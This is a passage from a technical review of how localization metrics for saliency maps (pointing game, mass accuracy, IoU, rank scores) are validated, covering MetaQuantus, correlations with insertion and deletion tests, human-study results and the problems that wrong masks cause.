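A metric should also give a good map a lower score when the mask belongs to a different image. Researchers who score object outlines use this as a standard test. *Structure-measure* (2017) applies it to 1,000 images, with 100 random swaps for each, and counts how often a map's score rises with the wrong mask. It tests only the best 41.8% of 5,000 maps.

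*Enhanced-alignment Measure for Binary Foreground Map Evaluation* (2018) reports that IoU and F1 gave the wrong mask a higher score in 0.005% of cases on average over four datasets. The paper's new measure did so more often, in 0.052% of cases, but all the measures it tested did well.

This test is probably too easy to choose between metrics. The second paper used only maps with an F1 of at least 0.8, so the wrong mask could score a higher F1 than the right one only if it overlapped the map even more closely. Attribution maps seldom fit a mask so well. With planted signals, a harder version would use the mask of another object in the same image. A map that highlights every conspicuous object would then score about as well on the wrong mask as on the right one.

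### Small and destructive disturbances

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, test metrics without assuming that any map is correct. Their framework, MetaQuantus, checks two requirements. Noise resilience requires that a metric's scores barely change after a disturbance too small to alter the predicted class. Adversary reactivity requires that the scores change clearly after a disturbance large enough to alter that class.

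The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute saliency maps for a set of images with several attribution methods, and score them with the metric.
2. Add noise to the images or multiply the model's weights by random factors, then compute and score the maps again. Repeat this five times for both small and destructive disturbances.
3. Compare the scores before and after with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives a p-value. A high p-value counts in the metric's favour after small disturbances, and a low one after destructive disturbances.
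4. Compare rankings. After small disturbances, count how often each attribution method keeps its rank on an image. After destructive ones, count how often a map's score falls.

Steps 3 and 4 each give two numbers between 0 and 1, and the average of all four is the meta-consistency score. The table compares the pointing game with mass accuracy. The first two columns give the meta-consistency score averaged over both kinds of noise, and the other columns show how often scores fell after destructive noise.

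| Images | Meta-consistency: pointing | Meta-consistency: mass | Fell after image noise: pointing | Fell after image noise: mass | Fell after weight noise: pointing | Fell after weight noise: mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.54 | 0.58 | 20% | 57% | 3% | 36% |
| MNIST digits | 0.59 | 0.55 | 11% | 55% | 0% | 5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.58 | 0.54 | 8% | 46% | 0% | 6% |
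| Digits on photographs | 0.69 | 0.62 | 53% | 79% | 0% | 22% |

Mass accuracy has the better overall score on ImageNet, but the pointing game scores higher on the other three datasets. The ImageNet lead of 0.04 is also smaller than the standard deviation of the mass score (0.07), so these results don't establish which metric is better overall.

The overall scores are also low. Hedström and colleagues included, as a check, a dummy metric that returns the same scores whatever the map looks like. It passes both noise-resilience checks perfectly and fails both reactivity checks, so its overall score is 0.5. When the researchers disturbed the weights on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the pointing game got exactly the same four numbers as this dummy.

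The separate columns are more informative than the average. Mass accuracy responded to destruction more often than the pointing game did on every dataset. The pointing game's high stability offset this in the average, but high stability is easy to achieve when a score can only be 0 or 1.

Using p-values adds to this advantage. If small noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, the p-values average about 0.5, however small the changes are. They approach 1 only when almost no scores change, which often happens when each score is just a hit or a miss. A direct measure, such as the average change in score relative to the gap between two attribution methods, would be easier to interpret.

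### Why the scores fell so rarely

Hedström and colleagues attribute the weak reactions to large masks. Their masks are boxes that cover about 35% of the image for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (up to 64% in some cases) and 25% for the digits on photographs. Even a scattered map can have plenty of its relevance inside such a box. The better results for digits on photographs fit this explanation, but that test also used different backgrounds and a different network. A planted mask that covers 2% or 3% of the image would be a better test.

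Another possible explanation is that the relevance didn't scatter. Hedström and colleagues expect destructive noise to spread it out, but maps from randomized networks can still outline the object. If that happened here, the localization score correctly stayed high, and the attribution method was at fault. Scoring the same disturbed maps against a small planted mask, with an edge detector for comparison, would help distinguish these explanations.

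The mass accuracy scores may also have been erratic, because Hedström and colleagues kept negative relevance in the maps and their formula for the ratio has no step to remove it.

Another experiment on ImageNet compared four localization metrics on a convolutional network and two vision transformers. The pointing game did poorly on all three models, mass accuracy generally did better, and rank accuracy and top-k intersection scored highest by narrow margins. The maps came from only two attribution methods, so this is modest evidence for rank scores.

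However, rank scores can be unstable on sparse maps. If every pixel of the map with one correct pixel gains a random value between 0 and 0.001, its mass accuracy falls only from 1 to about 0.96. Its AUROC still averages 0.55, but the noise now determines the order of the other 99 pixels, so a single noisy copy could easily score 0.46 or 0.64 (the standard deviation is 0.09).

Stability also doesn't prove that a metric measures the right thing. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this, and the dummy metric illustrates it.

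### Agreement with tests that alter the image

Other evaluation methods change the image according to the saliency map and measure how the model's output changes. They need no mask, so they provide separate evidence. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared four of these methods with the pointing game on ImageNet photographs. They scored maps from eight attribution methods and, for each attribution method, correlated the scores across images. The table gives the range of these correlations over the eight attribution methods for ResNet-50.

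| Test | What it does | Correlation with the pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Adds pixels to a blank image, most relevant first, and tracks the class score | −0.22 to −0.13 |
| Deletion | Removes pixels from the image in the same order | −0.05 to 0.09 |
| Average drop | Multiplies the image by the map and measures the fall in the class score | −0.30 to 0.08 |
| ROAD | Works like deletion, but fills each gap with values estimated from nearby pixels | −0.13 to 0.06 |

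Vandersmissen and Oramas conclude that good localization does not imply a good explanation, and advise against using the pointing game and similar tasks. The correlations are weak. A score of 0 or 1 caps them, but only at about 0.70 for the lowest hit rate in this study (80%) and 0.53 for the highest (93%), if the other scores are normally distributed.

Whether the pointing game is at fault is less clear, because the other tests don't agree well with each other either. Insertion and deletion results had correlations of −0.64 to −0.72, which Vandersmissen and Oramas interpret as reflecting opposite ideas of a good explanation. But the images may account for part of the negative correlation. When a model is very confident about an image, its class score tends to stay higher during both insertion and deletion, which improves the insertion result and worsens the deletion result whatever the map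 shows. Comparing several maps of the same image would remove this effect.

They also blurred the maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, the average drop improved from 97% to 45%, while pointing accuracy hardly changed (from 81.7% to 82.1%). They count this against the pointing game because the metric doesn't respond to how sparse a map is. But the same result could count in the metric's favour if the goal is resilience to noise, because a light blur leaves the highest region in roughly the same place.

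The advice only partly applies to planted signals, because the study used boxes around objects in ordinary photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas call evaluation against true masks the most accurate approach, but warn that datasets with these masks are expensive, often simpler than real photographs, and often dependent on what people consider relevant.

### Agreement with human performance

A map may also be judged by whether it helps people. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 320 online participants, 161 for ImageNet photographs and 159 for photographs of dog breeds. Participants saw an image with the model's predicted label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Most also saw an explanation, such as a Grad-CAM map or an extremal perturbation map. No participant saw more than one kind of explanation, and each answered 30 scored questions.

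The researchers then scored the maps for 150 correctly classified photographs from each dataset with the pointing game, IoU and box accuracy, using boxes drawn by people. They correlated these scores with the accuracy of the participants who had seen the maps.

| Maps | IoU | Pointing game | Box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Grad-CAM on dogs, and extremal perturbations on both datasets | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 | −0.12 to 0.07 |

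With 150 images, a correlation of 0.22 has a 95% interval of about 0.06 to 0.37, so the relationship for Grad-CAM on ImageNet is probably real but weak. The correlations in the second row are indistinguishable from zero.

The true correlations may be somewhat stronger than the measured ones, because the study had only about two answers for each combination of image and explanation. Accuracies based on so few answers are very noisy, which weakens the measured correlations. For example, if true accuracy averaged 80% and varied between images with a standard deviation of 20 points, a true correlation of 0.35 would be measured as about 0.22. Correlations measured near zero would still be near zero after correcting for this noise.

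A bigger limitation is that every image in this comparison had a correct label, so participants who accepted every label would have scored 100%. The correlation therefore measures whether people accept correct labels more often when the map is well placed, not whether the map helps them catch mistakes.

The study also included heatmaps from a detector that finds conspicuous objects without using the classifier. Across all the ImageNet images, including misclassified and deliberately altered ones, users were right 72.1% of the time with these heatmaps, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with extremal perturbations and 72.4% with only the confidence score. The differences between the three kinds of heatmap were not statistically significant, so the two based on the classifier offered little extra benefit in this task.

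That is understandable, since people can usually see where the dog is without a heatmap. A planted signal could be different, because if a model relies on a faint watermark, the user learns something new from a map that highlights it. To test whether localization scores predict usefulness for planted signals, researchers could ask participants which feature the model relies on, then correlate their answers with the scores. Nguyen and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat a localization score as a measure of usefulness, but they don't show that the score fails to measure localization.

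### When the mask is wrong

The tests with reference maps at the start of this section assume that the mask is correct, so they can't reveal scoring errors caused by a wrong mask. If the model uses only four of the ten signal pixels, a map that marks exactly those four has an IoU of 0.4 and an AUROC of 0.7, while the full mask scores 1 on both. Both metrics would therefore pass the reference test but give a higher score to the map that less accurately shows which pixels the model uses.

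Planting the signal removes some annotation errors because the experimenter knows its position to the pixel, while annotators may disagree about where an object ends. *Structure-measure* imitates such disagreements by slightly altering the outline of the mask. Making the same change to a planted mask can show whether a ranking of attribution methods depends on a pixel or two at the edge.

Hedström and colleagues note that even labels from synthetic data may not match the model's decisions, and that only perfect knowledge of the model would give a true answer.

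Geiger and colleagues took Integrated Gradients maps for medical images and set all relevance outside the expert-drawn masks to zero, which gives a perfect mass accuracy by construction. They then replaced pixels in order of relevance, expecting the classifier's confidence to drop quickly, but it didn't on any of their three datasets. The classifiers may have used information outside the masks, or the replacements may have distorted the images so much that the test was unreliable. The researchers couldn't tell these explanations apart from the experiment, so they decided not to use such tests to judge whether their maps were faithful.

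A stronger reference map would come from the model itself. If some pixels cannot affect the network's output, as in the disconnected version of Rao and colleagues' grid, any relevance on those pixels is certainly wrong. For an ordinary network, the reference map could use measured weights for each part of the signal, like those of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues. If removing one corner changes the answer and removing the rest does not, the reference map should mark that corner, and a suitable metric should score a map of that corner above a map of the full mask.
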